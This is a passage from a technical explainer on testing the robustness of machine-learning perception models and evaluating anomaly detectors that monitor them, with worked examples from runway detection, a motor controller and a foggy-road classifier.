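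- document how they selected, generated or altered the test data.

The draft also recommends checking the model again when developers adapt it to particular hardware, because less precise arithmetic can change its outputs. To measure adversarial robustness, it proposes using the share of inputs that the model misclassifies when disturbances are limited to a fixed maximum size. It sets no general limit for an acceptable result, because that depends on what the model is used for.

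Under Part 3, a system can also be robust because it recognises a disturbance and hands control to an operator. The assessment can then measure how well the system detects unfamiliar inputs, and the developers need evidence about the handover as well as the model.

Part 3 was still a draft in spring 2026. BSI, the British standards body, issued its version of the draft, *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3 Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), on 2 February. The Serbian standards institute lists the public enquiry on the ISO/IEC draft as closed on 28 April 2026. The text can still change before publication, so a developer who follows it should record which version they used.

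### When a generated test stops making sense

Software can produce any number of altered pictures, but some are useless as tests. If fog is too thick for anyone to see a lorry, even a better classifier could not avoid wrongly answering "road clear". *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representation of pictures, leaves out the highest severity level of ImageNet-C because the distortion often hides the object.

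An alteration can also change the correct answer. Saxena and colleagues compared the models' answers on altered pictures with the answers for the originals. Inverting the colours can make the original answer wrong if the question asks for the colour of a car, as can turning the picture upside down if the question asks what is at the top. Some of the 10-point losses from these two changes may therefore come from outdated answers rather than fragile models. Checking the affected questions would show how much of the loss this explains.

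Developers can discard invalid pictures with a validity check. One type uses an anomaly detector trained on ordinary pictures, which removes any test picture that looks too unlike them. Distribution-aware test generation builds this check into the search for errors:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all altered pictures x′ with p(x′) ≥ τ

Here p(x′) estimates how plausible the altered picture is, and τ is the lowest plausibility the tester accepts. The estimate may come from a model that has learned to compress and rebuild the training pictures and rebuilds implausible ones badly. The search then looks for realistic pictures that the classifier gets wrong, rather than noise patterns that no camera would produce.

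The check assesses whether a picture is plausible, not whether its label is correct. A realistic picture of thick fog passes even if the lorry is no longer visible and the label still reads "vehicle ahead". The check may also discard every foggy picture if the training set contains hardly any fog, even though the developers generated those pictures to test how the classifier handles it.

The images that a detector flags as anomalous are often those that the model gets wrong, so using a detector to filter test images can remove the failures that the test should find. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) compared how well 20 detectors pick out an image classifier's errors on ImageNet-C. One of the simplest takes the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any label and treats a low value as suspicious. Given one wrong and one right answer at random, it rated the wrong one as more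 suspicious in 84% to 86% of cases, depending on the group of corruptions. This ability to pick out errors makes it useful in operation.

Filtering out suspicious answers before measuring accuracy could make a classifier seem more robust than it is. As a rough example, suppose a classifier is right on 700 of 1,000 altered pictures. Suppose also that the suspicion scores of its right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one 85% of the time. A filter that removes 10% of the right answers would then remove about 57% of the wrong ones. This would leave 630 right answers and about 128 wrong ones, so the measured accuracy would rise from 70% to 83% without any change to the classifier.

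The developers can guard against this by keeping the discarded pictures and asking people to label a random sample of them. If people can still see the lorry in most of the sample, the filter is deleting valid tests. The developers can also use a check that does not depend on the classifier or the car's own detector, such as a driving simulator that calculates how much contrast remains between the lorry and the fog. Developers who use a filter should report the accuracy both before and after filtering.

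Pictures in which nobody can see the lorry still belong in the detector's test set, because a real camera may produce them and the car then needs to reject them.

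## Setting the anomaly detector's targets from the robustness results

A detector should accept inputs where the model is robust and flag them where the model's error exceeds the tolerance. Developers can therefore use the results of a robustness test to set the detector's requirements. In the fog test, the classifier met its 80% accuracy requirement at a visibility of 100 metres and dropped below it at about 88 metres. The detector should therefore accept pictures taken when visibility is 100 metres or more and reject those taken when it is below 88 metres.

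The developers' first plan left a border zone from 70 to 100 metres between the pictures the detector must reject and those it must accept. That is wide enough for a detector whose estimate of visibility could be off by 15 metres. But if the 80% requirement applies wherever the system accepts pictures, the zone shrinks to 12 metres, from 88 to 100. With the threshold at 94 metres, the estimate can then be off by no more than 6 metres. Developers who can't build such a precise detector can improve the classifier until it passes at 70 metres, or require the system to work only at 118 metres or more. Either change restores the 30-metre zone.

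Developers can use the same results to work out how many errors a given detection rate lets through. At 50 metres, the classifier gets 460 of 1,000 pictures wrong. A detector that rejects 99% of these pictures, at the same rate whether the classifier is right or wrong, lets through about 5 errors, while one that rejects 90% lets through about 46. Whether 46 is too many depends on what happens after an error and how often the car meets such fog.

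The same error can also be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Dreossi and colleagues on a car's obstacle detector, whose mistakes were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. Developers could set a stricter threshold for the anomaly detector in those situations and a looser one elsewhere. Ferreira and colleagues consider this promising but found no work that had tried it for anomaly detectors.

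### What a detector can measure

A detector can measure the operating conditions, the input, or the model's response to the input. Dario and colleagues built one detector of each kind for their runway system and connected them in series, so an image rejected by either of the first two never reaches the model.

Their first detector compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the written limits of the operating domain. Because it consists of explicit rules, engineers can verify and certify it. However, it reacts only to position and attitude, so it cannot detect fog.

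The second detector measures four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which is higher when the pixel values are more varied. Dario and colleagues fitted a curve to the values of each property in the training images. The detector rejects an image if any of its four values falls at the extremes of its curve, for example in the outer 1%.

Such statistics are good at revealing sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but an overturned lorry on a sunny day may leave all four almost unchanged. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds each picture, is more likely to detect the lorry. Testers also use autoencoders to filter out implausible pictures. But two networks trained on the same pictures can learn different features, so the autoencoder may accurately rebuild a picture that the classifier gets wrong, and therefore fail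 to flag it.

A safety team can develop an input detector without access to the model, but the detector contains no information about the model's weaknesses. Ferreira and colleagues recommend an input detector when the operating domain is clearly defined and the model is reliably right inside it. If the model also makes errors on ordinary inputs, they prefer a detector that uses the model itself.

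The third detector that Dario and colleagues built uses the model's internal features, the numbers that its layers compute from an image. During development, it records the range of each feature over groups of images that the model got right. In use, it rejects an image whose features fall outside all the recorded ranges. Other detectors of this kind use the model's confidence in its answer, or reject an input if several models give different answers. Some check consistency over time. For example, if a lorry disappears from one video frame and returns in the next, at least one of the answers is probably wrong.

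Internal features contain a lot of information, but Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which layer to use, and the best choice varies between data sets. Using internal features also makes the cause of an alarm harder to find, because an unusual internal state can come from an unusual image or from the model processing an ordinary image incorrectly. The system should reject the answer in both cases, but the engineers may need more training data for the first and a different model for the second.

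Published results are an unreliable guide to choosing among these detectors. In an earlier benchmark by Ferreira and other researchers, several methods performed poorly even though the papers that introduced them had reported good results. Developers therefore have to compare candidates on their own model and disturbances.

### Three scores

Most detectors reduce what they measure to a single number. For a classifier, the simplest score comes from the final stage, which gives each label k a number z_k, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits for all K labels into probabilities that add up to 1:

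p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability the model assigns to any class. A low value suggests that the input may be misclassified or out-of-distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a detector in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016).

The energy score uses the denominator of the same fraction:

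S = log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

A low S is suspicious because it means no label received a high logit. Many papers use the negative of S, called the energy, so a high energy marks an unusual input.

The two scores can disagree, as in these invented results for the car's classifier:

| Picture | Logit for "vehicle ahead" | Logit for "road clear" | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
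| Lorry in clear air | 6 | 2 | 0.98 | 6.02 |
| Lorry in dense fog | 2 | −2 | 0.98 | 2.02 |
| Half-hidden lorry in clear air | 6 | 5 | 0.73 | 6.31 |

The softmax probability depends only on the differences between the logits, so it is the same for the first two pictures. The energy score separates them because fog has lowered both logits. For the half-hidden lorry, the softmax probability is low because the two logits are close, while the energy score looks normal.

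A softmax probability of 0.98 does not mean that the classifier is right 98% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that this score is misleading as a measure of confidence, and according to *Igeood* (2022), a paper on a rival method, networks tend to put too much probability on one label. The score can still be useful if it tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of several such scores. None was best on every data set and model, but the maximum softmax probability did best overall.

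The Mahalanobis distance does not need logits, so it also suits models that estimate a quantity. It measures how far an input's features φ are from their average μ in the training data, taking into account how the features normally vary together:

D = √((φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair is related. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An input with the values 2 and 2 has a distance of about 2.1, while one with the values 2 and −2 has a distance of about 8.9 because one feature is high when the other is low. A detector that checked each feature separately would treat the two inputs alike.

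For a classifier, developers usually compute the average features for each label and measure an input's distance to the nearest average. The method assumes that the features form a roughly bell-shaped cloud around each average. If the cloud is curved or has gaps, an unusual input can still lie close to the average.

### Choosing and judging a threshold

Developers need a threshold to turn a score into a decision. They should set it on held-out data, which they did not use to build the model or the detector. Suppose the car's developers allow false alarms on 2% of the pictures that the system must accept. They collect 1,000 such pictures, sort them by score from most to least suspicious, and put the threshold between the 20th and the 21st. Because only 20 pictures score above the threshold, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 1% to 3%. The developers then apply the same threshold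 to pictures from thick fog and measure the detection rate, which is the share of those pictures that the detector rejects.

A threshold set on the training data can be much too strict. Dario and colleagues give the example of excluding 1% of the training images on each of the runway detector's four image properties, which excludes at most 4% in total. In their test on undisturbed images of other runways, the detector rejected about 19%. Some of those images were outside the operating domain, so not every rejection was a mistake, but developers who relied on the training data would have expected far fewer rejections.

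Researchers often compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

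Suppose three foggy pictures have suspicion scores of 9, 7 and 4, and four clear pictures have scores of 5, 3, 2 and 1. There are 12 possible pairs of one foggy and one clear picture, and the foggy picture has the higher score in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. But to catch all three foggy pictures, the detector must also reject the clear picture with a score of 5. A quarter of the clear pictures then cause false alarms, which the AUROC alone does not show.

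The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is closer to what a developer needs to know. To calculate it, testers choose the threshold at which the detector catches 95% of the anomalous inputs, and then measure the share of ordinary inputs that it rejects. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the two measures correspond as follows:

| AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection |
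|---|---|
| 0.85 | 57% |
| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

Some papers instead treat ordinary inputs as the ones to be identified. Their "false positive rate at 95%" is the share of anomalous inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the ordinary ones. The two versions can differ widely for the same detector, so a requirement should state which one it uses.

### When anomalies are rare

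A detector with 95% detection and 5% false alarms looks very good in a laboratory test. If the test set has equal numbers of ordinary and anomalous inputs, 95% of its alarms are right. In use, anomalies are usually much rarer. Of 100,000 inputs, suppose that 1% are anomalous:

| | Anomalous | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector rejects | 950 | 4,950 | 5,900 |
| Detector accepts | 50 | 94,050 | 94,100 |
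| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 950 of the 5,900 alarms (16%) are right. With the same detector, 68% of the alarms would be right if 10% of the inputs were anomalous, and about 2% would be right if 0.1% were anomalous.

A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 100,000 in less than three hours, so 4,950 false alarms would mean about one every two seconds, which no driver would put up with. For half the alarms to be right at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 1%.

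Developers therefore need to estimate what share of inputs are anomalies before they can say what false-alarm rate is acceptable. Some measures of detector quality also depend on this share, including the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of anomalies caught. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel list the score of a random detector next to each of their results.

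### Should the detector look for unfamiliar inputs or for errors?

Each of the 950 right alarms flags an anomalous input, but the classifier may still have classified that input correctly. Suppose the anomalous inputs are pictures taken at a visibility of 50 metres, where the classifier is wrong on 46%, and the rest are taken in clear air, where it is wrong on 4%. The classifier then makes 460 errors in fog and 3,960 in clear air. Even a perfect detector of foggy pictures would stop only 460 of the 4,420 errors, or about 10%.

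This is one reason why Guérin and colleagues judge detectors by the network's errors. Another is that nobody can say exactly when an input becomes unfamiliar. When they brightened the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by factors of two, three and four, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. People can disagree about whether the pictures brightened by a factor of two are unfamiliar, but the network's answers can be checked against the test pictures' labels.

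To see how much the choice matters, the researchers tested two networks on 27 sets of unusual pictures, each mixed with ordinary test pictures. Some sets showed objects the network had never learned. Others contained adversarial examples, or pictures with blur, coarser pixels or altered brightness. Since they knew which pictures were unusual, the researchers could simulate a detector that identified them perfectly.

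With unknown objects, every rejection by this perfect detector was justified, because the network had no correct label to choose. In most cases, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, which were the ones on ordinary pictures. With altered pictures and adversarial examples, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many of the network's correct answers.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors, including the maximum softmax probability, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance. The ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch unusual pictures or the model's errors. Outside-the-Box, which rejects inputs whose features fall outside the ranges recorded in training, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way on unusual pictures. The comparison used the best-performing threshold for each score, so it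 gives little evidence of how well developers could set thresholds in advance.

If a detector is scored by the network's errors, developers should also leave misclassified training pictures out when they build it. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures. If those pictures count as normal, they stretch the recorded ranges, and the detector accepts more errors. When Guérin and colleagues left such pictures out, the average share of errors caught by a simple version of Outside-the-Box rose modestly, from 75% to 77%. The share of its rejections that were justified fell very slightly but stayed at about 68%.

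The main objection to scoring by errors is that developers can count errors only under conditions they have tested. Suppose they have 20 labelled pictures of smoke from separate drives, and the classifier gets all of them right. Scoring by errors then counts every smoky picture the detector rejects as a false alarm. But a classifier that is wrong on 14% of smoky pictures would still get 20 in a row right about one time in twenty, so the developers do not yet have good grounds to rely on their classifier in smoke.

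Dario and colleagues say their input detector follows a precautionary principle, rejecting unfamiliar images as potentially dangerous whether or not the model would have failed. The case for precaution is strongest for unknown objects. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing in front of a car whose model has no category for dogs. The model can't label the dog correctly, so the system gains nothing by waiting for evidence of an error.

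Developers can use both principles in one set of targets. Where they have tested the model thoroughly, the detector should reject the inputs that the model gets wrong and accept the rest. Elsewhere it should reject every input, provided that the fallback is safer than an untested answer. If rejecting smoky pictures interrupts too many journeys, the developers can test the classifier thoroughly on smoky pictures. If it passes, they can change the target for smoke from "reject" to "stay quiet".

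### A motor controller, from tolerance to alarm

Scholz and colleagues applied the whole procedure to a controller for an electric motor. To drive the motor, the controller needs to know the angle of the rotor, the part that turns. A physical sensor normally measures this angle, but to save cost and space, they used a neural network that estimates it from the motor's currents and voltages.

They began with a definition of robustness that includes a probability. Let T be the network's estimate, M the disturbance and m one particular strength of it. The network is robust if, for every m in the robustness domain,

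Pr(d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α) ≥ p

The expression do(M) = m means that the tester applies the disturbance deliberately instead of waiting for it to occur. The distance d is the resulting change in the estimated angle, α is the target tolerance, and p is 0.95. In words, at every strength of disturbance in the domain, at least 95% of the estimates must stay within the tolerance.

To find the tolerance, they added errors to the angle in a simulation and observed the motor's speed. They set limits of 2% for the speed deviation and 10 milliseconds for its duration. At the loads they tested, the motor stayed acceptable in 99.5% of cases even with a constant error of 5 to 10 degrees in one direction. But they chose a tolerance of 3 degrees either way, to leave a margin for errors that build up as the controller reacts to its own estimates.

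They then applied seven disturbances to the network's inputs. The ranges for gain, bias and Gaussian noise come from the specifications of typical current sensors, and the other four are assumptions about plausible faults.

| Disturbance | What it does to the input | Robustness domain | At least 95% of estimates within 3 degrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Multiplies it by a factor | 0.95 to 1.05 | Yes |
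| Bias | Adds a constant | −0.667 to 0.667 | Not throughout |
| Gaussian noise | Adds random noise with a given standard deviation | 0 to 0.0133 | Yes |
| Series shift | Shifts the currents or voltages in time | 0 to 8 time steps | Not throughout |
| Short fault | Adds a brief offset | −0.1 to 0.1 | Yes |
| Omission | Sets it to zero | 1 to 4 time steps | Yes |
| Constant fault | Keeps it fixed | 1 to 8 time steps | Yes |

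Scholz and colleagues consider the series shifts larger than those in typical real systems, which makes bias the more pressing failure. They suggest training the network on data with added offsets and using system-level checks to detect any bias that still causes errors.

The passes for short faults, omissions and constant faults are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because these faults affected only about 1% of the test data and the 95% requirement applied to all of it. A network that got every disturbed sample wrong would still pass if it was right on 96% of the others. Testers would have to count the errors on the disturbed samples alone to find out whether the network withstands these faults.

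The network's outputs also change when it is converted to run on the chip, which uses less precise arithmetic. Scholz and colleagues allowed the conversion to add at most 1 degree of error, and for more than 95% of the outputs the measured error was less than a third of that. They made this comparison without disturbances, so they advise keeping a further margin for noise and other faults.

The robustness results determined the detectors' targets. With no disturbance, every detector should reject as little as possible. For disturbances that the network withstands at every strength tested, the rejection rate should stay low, with a rise of up to about 10% allowed at the strongest setting. Where the network's performance declines, the rejection rate should rise with the strength of the disturbance. For bias and series shift, the alarms should start inside the robustness domain, where the network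 begins to violate the requirement.

Scholz and colleagues compared four detectors. Two use the Mahalanobis distance, one in full and the other in a simplified "diagonal" version that needs less computation. The other two estimate how common an input is. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on each training sample and adds up the curves, so an input far from all samples gets a low total. The histogram-based outlier score counts how often each feature's values occurred in training and rates rare values as more anomalous. These last two need more memory and computation, which are scarce in a motor controller.

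The table shows the approximate share of samples each detector rejected at the strongest disturbance, which could lie beyond the robustness domain. Without a disturbance, all four detectors rejected 3% or less of the samples.

| Disturbance | Target | Mahalanobis | Diagonal | Kernel density | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short fault, omission, constant fault | Low | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
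| Gain | Low | 60% | 18% | 78% | 83% |
| Bias | High | 20% | 5% | 50% | 65% |
| Series shift | High | 78% | 5% | 75% | 65% |
| Gaussian noise | High | 90% | 42% | 95% | 100% |

No detector met every target. The diagonal distance came closest to not reacting to gain, but it also hardly reacted to bias or series shift. The histogram score reacted most to bias but still accepted about a third of the biased samples. All four detectors met the target for the three brief faults, but these faults left 99% of the data undisturbed, so a detector that missed them completely would also have met it.

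Motor load, which was not among the seven disturbances, caused further false alarms. At low loads, where the detectors should have raised no alarms, the rejection rate reached 35% for the diagonal distance and 90% for the histogram score.

The white paper is inconsistent about gain. Its text lists gain both among the disturbances that the network withstands, for which the detector should not raise alarms, and among those that degrade the network's performance, for which it should. In the table of targets, the detector should not raise alarms for gain. With that target, the diagonal distance is the best of the four detectors and the histogram score the worst, but the ranking reverses if the detector should raise alarms. The developers could settle which target is right by checking how many estimates are off by more than 3 degrees at the strongest gain. For Gaussian noise, the paper names the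 diagonal distance as the best detector in one place and the histogram score in another, and the figures support the histogram score.

Combining the detectors would not solve the problem. Rejecting an input whenever any detector rejects it would catch more of the series shifts, but would also reject at least 83% of the samples at the strongest gain. Requiring all four detectors to agree would catch at most 5% of the samples with bias. The detectors respond to how unusual the currents and voltages are, and a change of gain makes them unusual without necessarily causing a large error in the angle.

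A check based on the physics of the motor can be more selective. For example, the three currents in a typical three-phase motor always add up to zero. If each current has its own sensor, a constant offset in one sensor makes the measured sum differ from zero, regardless of the network's estimate.

Even the figures in the table are probably better than the controller would achieve in use, because Scholz and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each detector and disturbance. In operation, the next disturbance is not known in advance, so each detector has to use one threshold for all disturbances.

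## Testing the model and the detector together

A classifier's error rate and a detector's rejection rate do not determine how many errors reach the rest of the system. At a visibility of 70 metres, the car's classifier gets 310 of 1,000 pictures wrong. Suppose the detector rejects 700 of the same pictures. If the 700 include every error, none gets through. If they include as few errors as possible, the detector stops 10 and lets 300 through. Multiplying the error rate by the share of pictures accepted (0.31 × 0.30) gives 93 undetected errors, but this is correct only if the detector rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate, which is no better than rejecting pictures at random.

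To find the real figure, developers have to run every robustness test through both components and sort the results into four cells, according to whether the model was right and whether the detector accepted the input:

1. Fix the model, the detector and every threshold before the test begins.
2. Apply the disturbance to the raw input, so that the model and the detector both receive it.
3. For each input, record whether the model's output is within the target tolerance and whether the detector accepts it.
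4. Count the four cells separately for each disturbance at each strength, and for the undisturbed inputs.

*AegisBench* (2026), which tests models that detect people in aerial search-and-rescue pictures, follows the same rule for thresholds. It sets one confidence threshold for each model on each data set, using clean validation pictures, and keeps it for all 28 test conditions, because a real system's threshold has to be fixed before a mission. It also adds haze or floodwater to the test pictures before cutting them into tiles, since both spread across a whole scene.

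### Deriving the three measures

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, derive safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost from the consequences of each answer. They give every outcome a safety return S, which is low if harm follows, and a mission return M, which is low if the system fails to do its job. They then compare three systems: the model alone, the model with its detector, and an imaginary model that is always right. The measures are averages over all test inputs:

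Safety gain = average of S(model with detector) − S(model alone)

Residual hazard = average of S(perfect model) − S(model with detector)

Availability cost = average of M(model alone) − M(model with detector)

For a classifier, the simplest choice is to set S to 0 when the system accepts a wrong answer and to 1 otherwise, and M to 0 when it rejects a right answer and to 1 otherwise. Each input then adds to at most one of the measures:

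| Model | Detector | S, alone → with detector | M, alone → with detector | Adds 1 to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | None |
| Right | Rejects | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | Availability cost |
| Wrong | Rejects | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 | Safety gain |
| Wrong | Accepts | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | Residual hazard |

The shares used so far are the totals divided by the number of inputs. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's own error rate. Safety gain divided by that error rate is the share of errors the detector catches, and availability cost divided by the model's accuracy is the detector's false-alarm rate.

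None of the three measures is informative alone, because a detector can raise its safety gain by rejecting more inputs. Random rejection is a useful baseline. A system that rejects a share r of its inputs at random has a safety gain of r times the error rate, so a detector that rejects the same share has to exceed that figure to be worth using.

Guerin and colleagues showed why the comparison matters by changing the lighting in CIFAR-10 test images and trying two detectors on a small network. One detector used features from the network itself, and the other used features from an autoencoder.

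| Detector | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network features | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.074 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 0.158 |

The detector that used the network's features rejected 23% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones, so it did no better than rejecting answers at random, although it reduced availability half as much as the other detector. The last column is not in the paper but can be calculated from the other three.

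### The runway system on ordinary images

Dario and colleagues used the three measures to test their runway system. After removing images outside the operating domain, they trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated on 1,458 images of five other runways. They kept all images of a runway in the same set because they are so similar that a random split would have leaked training data into the validation set.

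The model is YOLOv5-n, a small version of a widely used object detector, tuned on these images for 20 rounds. It draws a box around anything it classifies as a runway with a confidence above 0.695. The result for an image counts as wrong if the model misses the runway, places the box too inaccurately, or draws a box where there is no runway.

The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, one runway per image. The model got 20.2% of the images wrong, but the reported recall (the share of runways found) is 0.781, which would mean errors on at least 21.9%. The two figures may come from different settings, and the difference is too small to affect the comparison of detectors.

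The system runs three detectors in series: a position check, an image detector and a feature detector that uses the model's internal features. The table adds two columns calculated from the published results: the safety gain from rejecting the same share of images at random, and the error rate among the accepted images.

| Detectors | Safety gain | Gain from random rejection | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
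|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Features | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Position + image | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| Position + features | 0.074 | 0.056 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| Image + features | 0.071 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
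| All three | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

With all three detectors, residual hazard falls from 0.202 to 0.105, mostly because the system now rejects 40.8% of the images. On the 59.2% that it accepts, 17.7% of its answers are wrong (0.105 / 0.592), compared with 20.2% without detectors, so a pilot who receives an answer can trust it only slightly more than before. Rejecting the same share of images at random would have stopped 82 errors per 1,000 images, and the three detectors stopped 97.

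Adding the image detector to the other two does not help on ordinary images. It makes the system reject a further 13.1% of the images, and the model is wrong on 17.6% of these, the same error rate as among the images that the other two accept.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the detectors complement each other, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. That sum is 0.127, and the combined gain is 76% of it. Three detectors that rejected the same shares of images independently and at random would reach about 85%, so gains that nearly add up are weak evidence that the detectors find different errors. Better evidence is that the position check and the feature detector together leave a lower error rate among accepted images than either does alone.

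The figure for lost availability also needs correcting. The position check applies the operating domain's written limits on position, so the system should reject every image that fails it, even if the model reads the image correctly. Leaving these images out gives a fairer test of the other two detectors. Per 1,000 test images, 795 pass the position check, and the model gets 156 of those wrong. The other two detectors stop 51 of the 156 errors, while rejecting the same number of images at random would stop 40. They also reject 152 right answers. This is still poor, but the false alarms are about half of what the table suggests.

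### The runway system on disturbed images

In the second experiment, the researchers altered all 2,212 images with five corruptions (brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and Gaussian noise), each at three strengths, which produced 33,180 images across 15 settings. The corruptions do not change the recorded position or attitude, so the researchers used only the image detector and the feature detector.

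The table shows some of the results for the two detectors together. The last two columns are calculated from the published measures.

| Disturbance | Strength | Errors without detectors | Residual hazard | Images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Small | 28.1% | 0.033 | 83.7% | 20.2% |
| Fog | Small | 24.2% | 0.126 | 46.6% | 23.6% |
| Fog | Large | 29.3% | 0.009 | 95.6% | About 20% |
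| Frosted blur | Small | 27.2% | 0.184 | 30.7% | 26.6% |
| Frosted blur | Medium | 38.6% | 0.275 | 32.6% | 40.8% |
| Frosted blur | Large | 40.7% | 0.101 | 76.6% | 43.2% |
| Gaussian noise | Small | 31.9% | 0.000 | 99.8% | Too few images |

Under small Gaussian noise, residual hazard is zero because the system accepts only about 4 of the 2,212 images, though the model would have read 68% of the full set correctly. Residual hazard is also zero in five other settings, where the system rejects every image. These results are acceptable only if the aircraft can do without the runway detector whenever the image is noisy. They don't show whether the anomaly detectors can tell right answers from wrong ones.

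Medium frosted blur is the most worrying setting. It nearly doubles the model's error rate, from 20.2% to 38.6%, but the image detector rejects barely more of these images (19.4%) than of ordinary ones (19.1%). With both detectors, the model gets 27.5% of all images wrong without their being rejected, and the error rate is higher among accepted images than in the full set. A robustness test alone would have shown that the model fails under this blur, and a detector test alone that the rejection rate is low. The joint test shows that both happen on the same images. The developers need a better detector or a more robust model before they can allow such conditions.

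Averaging over the 15 settings would hide this. With the two detectors, the average residual hazard is 0.062, less than half the 0.131 on ordinary images, so the system appears safer on disturbed images. The average is low because six settings contribute zero, but the system is wrong on about 30% of the disturbed images it accepts.

The feature detector performs worst under noise. At medium strength, it rejects 37% of the right answers and only 6% of the wrong ones, so reversing its decisions would give better results. This is probably because it examines the features of the boxes the model has drawn. When noise makes the model miss the runway, there may be no box to examine, and the detector accepts the image. If so, a simple fix is to reject empty answers, since a runway should be in view during landing.

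Dario and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the feature detector's weak results. The detector depends on the model's internal features, so anything that disturbs the model also disturbs the detector. They therefore recommend filtering out unusual images with the image detector first and using the feature detector only on the rest. This works for noise, which the image detector rejects almost completely, but not for medium frosted blur, where most of the disturbed images still reach the feature detector.

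### From wrong answers to accidents

The runway test treats every image as a separate case and every error as equally serious, but when a system is moving, its images are connected and some errors are worse than others. Guerin and colleagues point out that reading a "speed limit 30" sign as "speed limit 20" is less serious than reading a stop sign as "speed limit 30". Developers can allow for this by giving the stop-sign error a lower safety return. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) adopts the three measures for a similar reason, since accuracy, precision and recall treat every misperception as equally hazardous.

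Developers can use a simulator to replay the same scenarios with and without the detector. Ferreira and colleagues describe how this lets developers count the dangerous behaviours that the detector prevents and the times it intervenes unnecessarily.

Guerin and colleagues tested a model and its detector together in a simulated car that brakes when the model identifies a pedestrian ahead. In each run, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scenario 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare, rain and missing pixels. The detector checked image contrast and whether objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next, and it stopped the car at any anomaly.

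| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with a wrong answer | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The detector catches three quarters of the errors when counted by frame, and it rarely interferes. Over whole journeys, it prevents half of the collisions (about four of eight) but reduces driving time by 80 percentage points. A false alarm affects only one frame in the first row, but it ends the journey in the second. Eight collisions are too few to estimate the safety gain precisely, but the loss of driving time is too large to be explained by sampling error.

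A false alarm can also be dangerous. In another test, a drone that had lost its position had to find somewhere to land. The model proposed landing zones, and the detector re-examined each at full resolution. If it rejected them all, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute where it was. The detector removed about 80% of the hazard as measured by wrong proposals, but about a third as measured by where the drone landed with and without the detector. If the detector rejects a good landing zone and there is no other, the drone may parachute onto a road. For some images, the drone would have been safer without the detector.

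The four-cell count assumes that rejecting an input always makes the system safe. Developers should test the fallback under the same conditions before relying on the count. For the car in fog, they should simulate the controlled stop as well as the classifier's answers.

### Risk-coverage curves

The four cells describe one threshold. To choose between thresholds, or between detectors, developers can draw a risk-coverage curve, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits to work by El-Yaniv and colleagues in 2010. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts. Selective risk is the share of errors among them:

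selective risk = (inputs wrong and accepted) / (inputs accepted)

The runway system with all three detectors has a coverage of 59.2% and a selective risk of 17.7%, which is one point on a risk-coverage curve. Changing the threshold gives the other points. With a good detector, risk falls steeply as coverage decreases, because the first inputs it rejects are mostly ones the model gets wrong. Rejecting inputs at random gives a flat curve.

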